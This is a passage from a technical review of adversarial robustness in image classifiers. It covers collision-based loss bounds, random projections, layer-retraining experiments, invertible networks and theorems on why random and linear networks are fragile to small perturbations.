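Keeping the second coordinate is better at a budget of 2, since no pair conflicts, but keeping the first is better at a budget of 3, because it still keeps one of the two pairs from conflicting. Training against a budget of 3 would therefore favour a layer that is worse at a budget of 2.

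Something similar may happen in the trained networks, but chance could also affect the results. Training starts from random weights, and Bhagoji and colleagues don't report repeating it, so we can't tell how much two networks with the same training budget would differ.

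## What happens in convolutional networks?

The fully connected networks above immediately shrink an image from 784 pixels to at most 300 numbers. Convolutional networks usually expand it first, with a convolution that can output many times more numbers than the image has pixels. In that case, the convolution's linear part merges no inputs, and the lower bound on robust loss doesn't rise. But a bad set of filters would give the same bound, so researchers have looked for other ways to compare convolutional layers.

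### The first convolution

Bhagoji and colleagues also tested a small convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Its first layer has 20 filters, each a 5 × 5 grid of weights. Each filter slides across the image one pixel at a time and, at each position, outputs a weighted sum of the 25 pixels under it. Without padding around the edges, a filter fits into a 28 × 28 image at 24 × 24 = 576 positions, so the 20 filters output 11,520 numbers, or about 15 per input pixel.

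Written as a matrix, this convolution has 11,520 rows and 784 columns. Each row has at most 25 nonzero entries, and the whole matrix uses only 500 different weights. The exact formula for collision distances after a linear layer still applies.

A layer can merge inputs even if it has more rows than columns. If all 20 filters were the same, the layer would output the same 576 numbers 20 times, and its null space would have at least 208 dimensions. Even with 20 different filters, the 20 outputs for one patch can't determine its 25 pixels. But two neighbouring patches together cover only 30 pixels and have 40 outputs, which are usually enough to determine all 30 pixels. A change that doesn't affect one patch's outputs normally affects those of an overlapping patch, so the null directions that Ozbulak and colleagues counted for single patches need not be null directions of the whole layer.

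Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound after the first convolution for networks they had trained adversarially with budgets of 1, 2 and 3. On both datasets, the convolution didn't raise the bound above that for the raw images. They attribute this to the output's effective dimension, which they describe as much larger than the input's. But a linear layer can't add independent directions, so the 11,520 outputs still vary in at most 784 directions, and the bound stays the same because the layer loses none of them.

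### The rest of the network

If neither convolution uses padding, the representations have these sizes:

| Stage | Shape | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 28 × 28 | 784 |
| First convolution and ReLU | 20 × 24 × 24 | 11,520 |
| First max pooling | 20 × 12 × 12 | 2,880 |
| Second convolution and ReLU | 50 × 8 × 8 | 3,200 |
| Second max pooling | 50 × 4 × 4 | 800 |
| Fully connected layer | 500 | 500 |
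| Output | 2 | 2 |

The fully connected layer is the first stage that outputs fewer numbers than the image has pixels, but earlier stages can still merge inputs through the ReLUs and the 2 × 2 max pooling. The first ReLU may cause little merging, though. If half its units are active, they supply 5,760 numbers, and 784 could be enough to determine the image if the active units are spread across it.

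Bhagoji and colleagues don't report bounds for these later stages. Pooling and stride (the number of pixels a filter moves at each step) are also design choices, and *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* (2025) reports better robustness after changes to them.

### Why the collision bound can't compare wide layers

Wang and Cullina point out that an injective feature extractor never raises the collision bound, so only layers that reduce the dimension can raise it. The intermediate representations of convolutional networks are generally much larger than the input, so the bound doesn't show how much each layer contributes to robustness.

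In a common version of ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, for example, the first convolution turns 3,072 numbers into 65,536. The last convolution still outputs 8,192, and the averaging step after it reduces them to 512. Judging by size alone, all the merging would happen at the end of the network.

An injective layer can still be a poor basis for a robust classifier because training may not find later layers that undo its distortions. Even convolutional networks with random weights are vulnerable to small changes in their inputs.

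### Adding a random projection

Wang and Cullina propose placing a random linear projection after the feature extractor and measuring collisions in the projection's output, which has fewer dimensions.

One way to build a random projection is to fill a matrix R with independent standard normal numbers. If R has k rows, it reduces the d numbers in the representation f(x) to k, where k is much smaller than d. *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (2020) uses such projections to detect attacks by comparing clean and attacked images in many random subspaces. A collision search instead uses the projection to discard some of the differences between representations, so two altered images can collide even if f itself is injective.

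The projection also makes the sizes of the singular values matter. For a linear extractor W = UΣVᵀ, the original formula cancels UΣ because it is injective. After the projection, the matrix is RUΣVᵀ. If k is smaller than the number of singular values, RUΣ isn't injective, so the formula can't cancel it. The row space of the combined matrix then tends to align more closely with the input directions that W stretches most.

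The earlier example with u = (0, 0) and v = (1, 4) shows the effect. Let W keep the first coordinate and multiply the second by s, and let R reduce the two outputs to one using random weights a and b. The combined layer is [a sb], so the collision distance is

½ |a + 4sb| / √(a² + s²b²).

| s | Collision distance without projection | Average with projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.06 | 0.50 |
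| 1 | 2.06 | 1.31 |
| 1,000 | 2.06 | 2.00 |

All three layers are injective, so the original measure can't distinguish them. With the projection, the layer that shrinks the second coordinate leaves u and v separated by little more than their difference in the first coordinate. The layer that stretches the second coordinate preserves nearly all the distance. This helps if the second coordinate separates the classes, but if it is noise, the larger distance may not help with new images.

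The descent search for ReLU networks could also handle a projection, because a projection is one more linear layer. For the first convolution and ReLU of the small convolutional network, each pair of images would require a cone program with 1,569 variables and 23,040 conditions on the signs of the ReLU inputs.

### What the projected dimension controls

The number of projected dimensions, k, determines how much the projection discards. If a linear extractor with n inputs is injective, projecting its output to n or more dimensions almost never merges inputs, and the measure becomes uninformative again. For an injective ReLU network, 2n + 1 dimensions are enough to avoid merging, by the argument from Puthawala and colleagues. If k is very small, so many pairs may collide that the bound is close to 0.693 for every layer.

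For a linear extractor in high dimensions, we can estimate how much of the distance survives between these extremes. Along an input direction with singular value s, the projection preserves about

s² / (s² + μ)

of the squared distance. The number μ is the same for all n directions and makes their shares add up to k, since the combined layer keeps a k-dimensional row space.

The next table compares two injective extractors for images of 784 pixels. One preserves all directions equally, while the other stretches 50 directions tenfold and leaves the remaining 734 unchanged. Each entry is the approximate collision distance for two images that are 6 apart.

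| Projected dimension | Equal extractor | Uneven extractor, images differ in stretched directions | Uneven extractor, images differ in other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 300 | 1.86 | 2.97 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 1.07 | 2.83 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 2.48 | 0.44 |

The extractors differ more clearly when k is smaller. Stretching the representation along directions in which the classes differ makes a pair harder to merge, and stretching it along other directions makes the pair easier to merge. Multiplying the whole representation by a constant has no effect, because μ scales with the square of that constant.

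For the equal extractor, the distance shrinks by a factor of √(k/n), as it does after a randomly oriented layer. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) uses the same rule for an attacker who controls a random subspace of the feature space. If that subspace has n₃ of the n₂ dimensions, about √(1 − n₃/n₂) of the distance between two representations lies outside the attacker's control.

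Comparing layers of different widths also requires the same k for each, because a larger projection would give one layer an advantage unrelated to its representation.

### What a random projection can't show

A trained later layer can keep useful directions that a random projection discards. In the example with s = 1, the layer [1 4] preserves the full collision distance of 2.06, while a random layer with one output preserves 1.31 on average. A high loss bound after a random projection therefore applies to classifiers that use this projection, but it doesn't rule out a robust classifier with a different next layer.

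A low value can be more informative. The projection, like any added layer, can't reduce the minimum loss. So if the exact minimum after the projection is low, some classifier on the original representation does at least as well on the images tested. But a low computed bound may only mean that the search was weak.

*Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters* (2023) uses random projections in a defence partly because they are known to approximately preserve distances between pairs of points. This guarantee covers only a fixed set of points, so it doesn't prevent collisions. An attacker who knows the projection can alter an image so that its representation changes only in directions the projection discards.

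According to Wang and Cullina, adding the projection gives non-trivial information about how well a representation suits a robust classifier. The result is a different quantity from the original bound, which assumed the best possible next layer. A randomly projected representation may be closer to what a later layer has to work with at the start of training, when its weights are random, than to what it can extract once trained.

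### Retraining part of a network

Another way to locate vulnerability is to freeze part of a network, retrain the rest and measure the accuracy under attack. Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, did this with a ResNet and a VGG network on CIFAR-10. They trained each network either normally or adversarially, then froze some layers, reset the others to random weights and retrained those with one of the two methods. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 in ℓ∞, so we can't compare their results directly with the ℓ2 bounds.

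The ResNet results show why it matters whether the later layers can adapt:

| Layers with ordinary training | Other layers, all with adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.0% | 48.4% |
| First convolution | Frozen beforehand | 85.6% | 14.1% |
| Final linear layer | Frozen beforehand | 84.9% | 45.1% |
| First convolution | Retrained afterwards | 84.4% | 47.6% |
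| First 5 convolutions | Retrained afterwards | 83.0% | 43.1% |
| First 10 convolutions | Retrained afterwards | 72.5% | 17.5% |
| All | | 94.5% | 0% |

Replacing the first convolution of a robust network with an ordinarily trained one reduces accuracy under attack from 48.4% to 14.1%, while replacing the final layer reduces it only to 45.1%. Bakiskan and colleagues take this as evidence that early layers matter more for robustness.

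But when they froze an ordinarily trained first convolution and retrained everything after it adversarially, accuracy under attack returned to 47.6%. The ordinary convolution had therefore kept most of the information that the robust network needed, but the later layers of the original robust network couldn't use it in that form. We would expect this from an injective first layer, though the experiment doesn't test for collisions.

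Freezing more of the ordinarily trained layers made recovery harder. When the freezing extended past a certain point in the third of the ResNet's four stages, the remaining layers couldn't learn and the network guessed at random. Bakiskan and colleagues suggest that the frozen layers had amplified the attacker's changes too much for the later layers to learn. Merging could also explain the failure. A collision bound for the frozen layers could help decide between the two explanations, since a high bound would mean that no later layers could have succeeded.

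They also tried the reverse, keeping adversarially trained early layers and giving the rest ordinary training:

| Convolutions with adversarial training | Cross-entropy under attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 0% |
| First 5 | 19.8 | 1.4% |
| First 10 | 10.7 | 12.5% |
| All | 2.3 | 45.1% |

The first five convolutions account for about half of the reduction in loss but almost none of the gain in accuracy. Bakiskan and colleagues prefer the loss because accuracy doesn't show improvement while nearly every answer is still wrong. But most of the early reduction in loss comes from wrong answers becoming less confident, so the importance of the early layers depends partly on the measure. Each experiment was run only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

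Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, used a similar method on VGG and ResNet models, splitting each network into six modules. When they retrained only the first two modules of an adversarially trained network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the network lost its robustness, but its clean accuracy barely changed. In a finer test on ResNet-18, they adversarially retrained increasing numbers of layers, starting from the input. The first layer contributed most, and retraining layers beyond the seventh brought little further gain.

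On ImageNet, where Siddiqui and Breuel tested only a ResNet-50, the middle modules also played a large part. They suggest this is partly because most of the parameters lie in the later modules, but they still conclude that retraining the early layers is necessary and sufficient for robustness. The results from Bakiskan and colleagues are less clear-cut, since their ResNet reached 43.1% accuracy under attack even with its first five convolutions frozen after ordinary training.

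Two other papers look for the layers that matter for robustness without testing every possible split. *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that if the early part of a network is robust and each later layer depends on it strongly enough, the later layers are robust too. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT* (2024) calculates a "criticality index" for each layer and adversarially trains only the layers it identifies as critical.

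Retraining experiments test what a particular training method can achieve with some layers held fixed, whereas the collision bound holds whatever the later layers are. An early layer can therefore determine the result of a retraining experiment without changing the bound.

### What attacks do to intermediate representations

Researchers can also leave the network as it is and follow an attacked image through its layers. Bakiskan and colleagues measured the change in each layer's output relative to the size of the clean output:

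‖f(x) − f(x + δ)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.

In the ordinarily trained network, this ratio grew as the image passed through the layers, while adversarial training limited this growth. The difference between the two networks' ratios increased fastest in the early layers. The ratio measures sensitivity, not how much the network merges inputs.

Siddiqui and Breuel plotted the activations for clean and attacked images in two dimensions. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the two groups already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. In adversarially trained networks, the two groups matched closely. Siddiqui and Breuel infer that attacks on ordinary networks create unusual representations, and that the attacks that still work on robust networks probably make one kind of normal representation resemble another.

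These plots don't show whether the attacks relied on collisions. Two altered images can collide at a representation that no clean image has, so a collision may look as unusual as the attacks on ordinary networks do. Even a complete overlap between two groups wouldn't show that a particular cat and a particular dog had the same representation.

*Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, a 2024 workshop paper, seems to contradict the emphasis on early layers. It tested ResNet152 models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and found that the intermediate representations of misclassified images still largely matched the original class. Attacking the classification at one intermediate layer also had little effect on the classifications at earlier or later layers. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) likewise found that many common attacks cause large changes at only a few points in a network.

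The findings may be compatible, because the representation of an attacked cat image can differ from that of any clean image and still be recognizable as a cat's. Early layers could pass on a change that later layers amplify into an error. Changing the early layers might then stop the attack, even though a classifier placed directly after the original early layers would still have recognized the cat.

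When an attacked image is still recognizable at an intermediate layer, the information about its class has survived up to that point, and the error arises later. But standard attacks are designed to change the final answer rather than to cause a collision at an earlier layer, so an attacker who searched for such a collision might find one within the same budget.

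## Is a network that merges nothing safe from small perturbations?

A network can misclassify a slightly altered image even if none of its layers has merged any inputs, because its later layers may make poor use of the information they receive. If a layer does merge inputs from two classes, the network must misclassify at least one of them.

For example, let class A contain u = (−3, −0.01) and class B contain v = (3, 0.01). An injective layer outputs (x₁, 100x₂), and the network adds the two outputs and predicts class B if the sum is positive. It classifies both points correctly, with sums of −4 and 4. The points are 6 apart, so their collision distance is 3. Yet an attacker who adds 0.05 to the second coordinate of u raises the sum from −4 to 1, and the network misclassifies u. A classifier that used only x₁ would withstand any change shorter than 3.

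### Attacks need smaller budgets than collisions

Mądry and colleagues' ordinarily trained MNIST network had an accuracy of 6.4% under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Making two raw images of different digits identical usually takes a budget near 0.5, because there is nearly always a pixel that is close to black in one and close to white in the other. The adversarially trained version still classified 89.3% of images correctly at 0.3, so few of them can have collided with images of other digits in its layers at that budget, unless the attacks missed many errors.

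For CIFAR-10 we can make the comparison in ℓ2. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examine a standard network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the ℓ2 length of such a change is at most

8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74.

In the 2021 paper by Bhagoji and colleagues, the bound for raw images of the two CIFAR-10 classes stayed at zero up to a budget of about 4. The attacks therefore succeed at less than half the budget at which raw images of those classes begin to collide.

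These figures don't rule out merging as the cause, since hidden layers can shorten collision distances. A network that can't merge inputs until its last step is a better test.

### Invariance-based adversarial examples

In their 2018 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues define the failure that comes from merging. Let G be the part of a network up to some hidden layer, up to the class scores or up to the predicted class. Let an oracle, such as a person, decide the true class of each image. An image x* is an invariance-based adversarial example for another image x if

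G(x*) = G(x), but the oracle puts x* and x in different classes.

The pair is then a collision between two classes. The definition doesn't limit the distance between the images, so such a pair doesn't show whether an attacker could make two ordinary images collide using only small perturbations.

If G includes the read-out (the final step from the representation to the class scores), a different read-out might still separate the two images.

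### Networks that run backwards

To study merging at the read-out alone, Jacobsen and colleagues built the fully invertible RevNet, an image classifier that is invertible up to that point. Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b. It passes a on unchanged and replaces b with s × b + t, where a small network computes the positive numbers s and the shifts t from a. To undo the block, we run the small network on a again, subtract t from the second half and divide by s. The small network can contain ReLUs and merge any number of inputs, because undoing the block doesn't require inverting it.

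The network turns an image of d numbers into d other numbers. The first C are the scores for the C classes. The read-out doesn't use the remaining d − C, which are called "nuisance variables". With ten classes and 784 pixels, there would be 774 nuisance variables. Although the network is invertible, its error on ImageNet was 29.5%, similar to 28.7% for VGG-19 and 30.4% for ResNet-18.

Because the network can run backwards, collisions at the read-out can be computed without a search. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the class scores from one image with the nuisance variables from another, and computed the input that produces this combination. On both MNIST and ImageNet, the resulting image looked like the second image but had exactly the same scores as the first, so all 1,000 ImageNet probabilities were unchanged. A gradient search on ResNet-152, which is not built to be invertible, also found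 images with approximately matching scores but different visible content.

They also trained an invertible network to tell apart two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10. It reached 100% accuracy. But one could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction, within a plane through a data point and a second point built by swapping nuisance variables. A second classifier, trained on the nuisance variables, didn't fail in this way. The representation still contained information about the radius, but the read-out used only part of it.

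### A training objective for the ignored information

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the failure partly to cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for predicting the training labels but not for using every feature that bears on the class. They describe this with mutual information, I(y; z), which measures how much knowing z reduces our uncertainty about the class y. If z_s stands for the class scores and z_n for the nuisance variables, an invertible network satisfies

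I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

Ordinary training raises the first term on the right. The last term is the information that the nuisance variables add once we know the scores. If the scores already determine the class on the training data, this term is zero, but the nuisance variables can still hold a second copy of the same information. That copy matters when an attacker changes the features that the scores depend on.

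Their alternative, the independence cross-entropy loss, adds a second classifier that tries to predict the class from the nuisance variables alone. The second classifier is trained to succeed, and the main network is trained to make it fail while keeping its own scores accurate:

minimize over the network, maximize over the second classifier: (cross-entropy of the class scores) − (cross-entropy of the second classifier).

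Jacobsen and colleagues prove that if the nuisance variables contain no information about the class, the scores keep all of that information even after certain changes to the data. The changes must not make the nuisance variables informative about the class again, and the scores and nuisance variables must not reveal more about the class together than they do separately.

On MNIST, swapping nuisance variables in a network with ordinary training could turn virtually any digit into any other without changing the scores. After training with the new loss, the same swap changed only the style of the digit.

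### Removing one pixel

In another experiment, which comes closer to a small perturbation, Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel at the left border of each MNIST training image, with its position indicating the class. They left the pixel out at test time. In a second version, they gave each class its own type of background texture during training and assigned the textures at random at test time.

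| Network | Training loss | Error without the pixel | Error with random textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network | Cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network | Independence cross-entropy | 34.7% | 60.0% |

All three networks made errors on fewer than 1% of the training images. With brightness from 0 to 1, removing one pixel changes an image by at most 1 in ℓ2 distance. Even an unusually close "3" and "7" are about 6 apart, so no collision could explain errors from a change this small. With one pixel removed, the invertible network got more than half the test images wrong, even though its representation still contained the whole digit.

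This is strong evidence that a network can fail without merging inputs before the read-out. But the added pixel is an unusually easy shortcut, so we can't infer from the error rates how a network trained on ordinary MNIST would respond to a change of the same size. The new loss also reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

### When merging protects against small changes

Merging more inputs does not always make a network easier to attack. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) give counterexamples in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. The extreme case is a classifier that always gives the same answer. It merges every input, but no perturbation can change its answer.

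A less extreme case is an MNIST classifier that first turns every pixel darker than 0.5 black and every other pixel white. This step merges huge numbers of images, but it also makes the classifier highly robust in ℓ∞, because most small changes don't push a pixel across the threshold. For a black and a white pixel, the collision distance is 0.5 with or without the step, so the merging does no harm there. But when pictures contain grey pixels, two that look like a "1" and a "4" to a person can become identical after thresholding.

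Training for robustness can even increase harmful merging. Jacobsen and colleagues took MNIST test images and moved each towards the most similar training image of another class, after shifting, rotating or otherwise aligning that image. With changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, people saw a different digit in 21% of cases. In those cases, networks trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations agreed with the new human label less than 5% of the time, because they had learned to ignore all changes of this size, including those that changed the digit people saw.

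### Why random networks are fragile

Theorems about networks with random weights show that small perturbations can succeed with no merging in the hidden layers. They start from a random linear classifier, which computes f(x) = w · x and uses the sign as its answer. The shortest change that brings x to the boundary between the two answers has length

|w · x| / ‖w‖.

This is the length of the part of x that points along w. If w has a random direction in d dimensions, that length is typically about ‖x‖/√d. A 784-pixel image with 100 white pixels and the rest black has a length of 10, so the distance is about 10/28 ≈ 0.36. By comparison, the closest 3s and 7s collide at a budget of about 3.

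*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends this result to networks with a fixed number of fully connected ReLU layers and one output. For any given input, a change of order ‖x‖/√d in the direction of the gradient (the vector of rates at which the output changes with each input coordinate) reverses the sign of the output with high probability. The change is too small to alter the true class of a real image, so the network must be wrong either before or after it.

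Bartlett and colleagues first prove that, for an input of length √d, the output is at most a constant and the length of the gradient is at least a constant. They then show that the gradient hardly changes within a fairly large ball around the input. Some ReLUs switch on or off inside the ball, but too few to change the gradient much. The network is therefore almost linear there, and a step of constant length along the gradient changes the output's sign.

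The theorem covers wide networks as well as narrow ones. When the input dimension d is large, a random layer with eight ReLUs per input coordinate is almost always injective, meaning it merges no inputs, since 7.65 per coordinate are enough. A network with one such hidden layer meets the theorem's conditions, so it is still fragile. Two unrelated inputs of length √d are about √(2d) apart, and making them collide in the hidden layer takes perturbations of length about √(d/2), which grows with d, whereas the successful attack has constant length.

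### What bottlenecks do in the proof

Narrow layers have a special role in the argument, but they don't cause the fragility. To show that the gradient is nearly constant, Bartlett and colleagues write the difference between its values at two inputs as a sum with one term per layer. Each term is the product of the gradient from the input to that layer, the change in which of that layer's units are active, and the gradient from that layer to the output. All these terms must stay small at every point in the ball.

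A ball contains infinitely many points, so they check a finite grid and show that the points in between behave similarly. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension. At ten points per direction, a grid in 784 dimensions has 10⁷⁸⁴ points, while one in 300 dimensions has 10³⁰⁰. The random weights have a small probability of failing at each grid point, and the sum of these probabilities over the whole grid must still be small.

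After a layer of 300 units, the ball's image has at most 300 dimensions, however wide the later layers are. Bartlett and colleagues therefore start a new, smaller grid at each bottleneck, meaning a layer narrower than every layer before it. The layers before the next bottleneck are at least as wide as this one, which makes failures rare enough for the sum of their probabilities to stay small. This approach removes an earlier theorem's requirement that each layer be much narrower than the one before.

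The theorem still requires the narrowest layer's width to exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. In the proof, that power is 240 times the number of hidden layers. Even with one hidden layer and the unknown constant set to 1, a network with 784 inputs would need more than 10¹⁹⁷ units in its narrowest layer, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover any real classifier. According to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, later work removed the width condition for fully connected networks.

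Depth can reverse the result. For a random network with at least d³ layers and suitable widths, Bartlett and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 0.9, the output is nearly the same for all inputs of equal length. Each random ReLU layer brings representations closer in direction. Two inputs at an angle of 90° are on average about 71° apart after one wide layer and 60° after two. With enough layers, neither a small perturbation nor a completely different input can change the sign of the output.

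Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks remain nearly linear after training. The invertible networks were trained, so they provide evidence about trained networks, but there is no comparable theorem for them.

### Random convolutional networks

Daniely and Mehalel prove a similar result for convolutional networks in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. If every input value is between −1 and 1, one gradient step of constant length changes the network's answer with probability at least 0.95. When most input values are well away from zero, the step is of order ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input values. Even changing a random linear classifier's answer takes a step of this order, so the result is essentially the best possible.

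Their proof sketch takes only a little arithmetic. Suppose that the output is at most a, that the gradient at the input has length at least C, and that the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Its length then stays at or above 2C/3 throughout that ball. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least

(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3,

which is more than a, so the sign flips.

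It is hard to show that the gradient varies so little, because a convolution reuses a small set of random weights many times, so its large matrix is far from fully random. Daniely and Mehalel split the input into spatial frequencies. A convolution acts on each frequency separately, so the large matrix breaks up into many small ones. Standard results on random matrices limit how much each small matrix can stretch its input, and together these limits give a limit for the whole layer.

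The theorem requires a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation, which rules out the ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. The number of channels (values stored at each position) also can't grow much from layer to layer. This excludes many image classifiers, whose first convolution turns one or three channels into dozens. An earlier theorem allowed any width, but its perturbations were larger than necessary.

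### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues study merging from the output side. They estimate the dimension of the region of all possible images that a network assigns to one class with confidence above 0.9. To sample this region, they start from random noise and change it step by step until the network's confidence in the class passes 0.9.

They then measure how the samples vary along perpendicular directions, where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances:

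participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Equal variance in three directions gives 3. Variances of 100, 1 and 1 give about 1.04, because almost all the variation lies in one direction.

For the standard CIFAR-10 network with 0% accuracy under attack, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of a single class. Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack tended to have lower-dimensional class regions, although nobody had trained them to have fewer dimensions. The most robust network still had a ratio of about 250.

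Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region which extends in nearly all directions comes close to every image, so an attacker can reach it from any image with a small change. In a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. Their measurements on real networks show the same trend.

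However, part of the correlation may come from the sampling method. Uniform noise has equal variance in all 3,072 directions. If a fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, the samples keep almost all of that variance, and the ratio must be close to 3,072. A robust network requires larger changes, which can reduce the variance more. The ratio may therefore partly measure fragility rather than a separate cause of it. In the strict sense, every region where confidence is above 0.9 has full dimension, because a small enough change in any direction stays inside the region.

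A network can also be fairly robust despite high ratios. One network with 43.2% accuracy under attack had ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. Samples from its class regions looked like noise. Recognizable animals appeared only in the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks, such as a deer region with a ratio of 80.

### The read-out of every classifier merges inputs

A ReLU network that turns 3,072 numbers into ten class scores has to merge inputs. Within each region where it is linear, at least 3,062 independent directions leave all the scores unchanged. This is true of every such CIFAR-10 network, robust or fragile, so the number of merged directions at the read-out can't explain why some are easier to attack than others.

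One step later, at the predicted class, a successful attack always merges inputs. If an attacker alters an image of a cat until the network classifies it as a dog, the altered image has the same output as every dog the network classifies correctly, so calling this a collision only restates that the attack worked.

Merging can therefore explain failures only in the layers before the read-out. A collision there causes failure if it joins two classes within the attacker's budget, but failure doesn't require a collision, since the invertible networks and the wide random ones fail without one.

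## Do compressed features make attacks cheaper?

A network can keep all the information in an image but base its decision on a small part of it, so an attacker only has to change that part. Researchers have traced this weakness to scores that use little of the difference between classes, features that share too few dimensions, and weight matrices dominated by a few rows or singular values.

### A linear network and 2ᵈ points

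Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, study an artificial problem where they can calculate both how far apart the classes are and how small a change fools the network. Each input is

x = Az,

where z is a list of d signs, each +1 or −1, and A is a d × d matrix of independent standard normal numbers. The last sign in z is the class. Every possible list of signs occurs once, so there are 2ᵈ points.

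Each input x is formed by adding or subtracting the columns of A, and its class depends on whether the last column is added or subtracted. That column has length about √d, so flipping only its sign moves x by about 2√d.

Their theorem has two parts, which both hold with high probability when d is large. First, any two points of different classes are at least α√d apart, for some constant α. Second, if a linear network outputs exactly +1 for one class and −1 for the other, then for any given point, a change whose length is bounded by a constant independent of d flips the network's decision.

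The proof of the first part counts pairs of points from opposite classes. The difference between the two points in a pair is a random vector, and the chance that it is much shorter than √d falls exponentially with d. For a small enough α, this chance falls faster than the number of pairs grows. The argument gives an α of about 0.3. With 784 inputs, a classifier that picks the class of the nearest data point would then withstand any change of size up to about 4.2.

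For the second part, multiplying the layers of a linear network together gives a single weight vector w for each output. Flipping any of the first d − 1 signs must not change the output, so w must be perpendicular to the first d − 1 columns of A. Only one direction in d dimensions meets this condition, so the network responds only to the part of the last column that points in this direction. The length of that part is the absolute value of a standard normal variable, which is below 2 in 95% of cases, however large d is. A change slightly longer than that part flips the decision.

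For example, let A have the columns (10, 0) and (3, 1):

| Signs | Input | Class |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | (13, 1) | + |
| −1, +1 | (−7, 1) | + |
| +1, −1 | (7, −1) | − |
| −1, −1 | (−13, −1) | − |

The closest points of different classes are 6.32 apart, so the nearest-point classifier withstands changes up to 3.16. The linear network cannot use the first coordinate, and a change just over 1 can make it misclassify a point.

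No other linear classifier is more robust on these four points, because no straight boundary between the classes stays more than 1 away from all of them. Doing better requires a boundary that bends. The network is fragile here because it is linear, and a linear network with a hidden layer wide enough to merge no inputs would be just as fragile.

### Tests with 12 inputs

Gao and colleagues tested the theorem with d = 12, which gives 4,096 points, and a linear network with 3,000 hidden units. They multiplied every column of A except the last by five. This doesn't affect the prediction, because the direction perpendicular to those columns stays the same, but it makes the nearest-point classifier look better. Without the scaling, some other point of the opposite class would often be closer than the one that differs only in its last sign.

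The theorem predicts the smallest successful change as a share of the last column's length. Gao and colleagues compared this with the share for the trained network, which they calculated from the angle between its weights and the last column. They also checked whether the network's weights pointed in the direction that the theorem assumes, where 1 means exactly that direction. Four of the ten runs show the range of results:

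| Run | Predicted share | Measured share | Match with the assumed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.181 | 0.197 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.998 |
| 9 | 0.148 | 0.166 | 0.999 |
| 7 | 0.074 | 0.779 | 0.080 |

The prediction was close in nine of the ten runs. In run 7, training produced different weights that also classified every training point correctly, and fooling the network took changes about ten times as large as predicted, on average. Even a linear network trained on such data can be less fragile than the theorem implies, because it can classify every point correctly without outputting exactly +1 and −1.

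In a further 50 runs, 20 networks classified all training points correctly, and 18 of these had weights close to the assumed direction. For those 18, the predicted share averaged 0.328 and the measured share averaged 0.365. A random matrix with 12 columns should give a predicted share of about 0.235 on average, so these 18 networks were less fragile than usual. Training may have failed more often when the share was small, because the network must then separate classes with a very narrow gap between them.

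### From linear networks to gradients

Close to any input x, a smooth network is roughly linear, and each class score changes only along its gradient. Gao and colleagues take two points, one a small step from x towards the nearest example of class 1 and the other a small step from x towards the nearest example of class 2. An attacker can give the first point the same two class scores as the second by adding only the part of their difference that lies in the plane spanned by the two gradients.

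This is the same projection that gives the collision distance after a linear layer, with the two gradients as the rows of W. The factor of ½ is missing because the attacker moves only one of the points.

If the gradients and the difference between the points have unrelated random directions, the projection keeps about √(2/d) of the length for d inputs, or 5% for 784 inputs. Training should at least partly align the gradients with the difference between classes, so this figure may exaggerate the weakness of trained networks. In tests on ReLU networks with 12 inputs, the projection kept about 33% of the length.

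The approximation only works near x. For larger changes, Gao and colleagues compare a straight path from an example to the nearest example of another class with the path an attacker takes by following the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. Per unit of distance, this difference changes by the gradient's length times cos θ on the straight path, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the path, and by the gradient's full length on the attacker's path. If the gradient has about the same length everywhere, the attacker's path is as long as the straight path times the average of cos θ.

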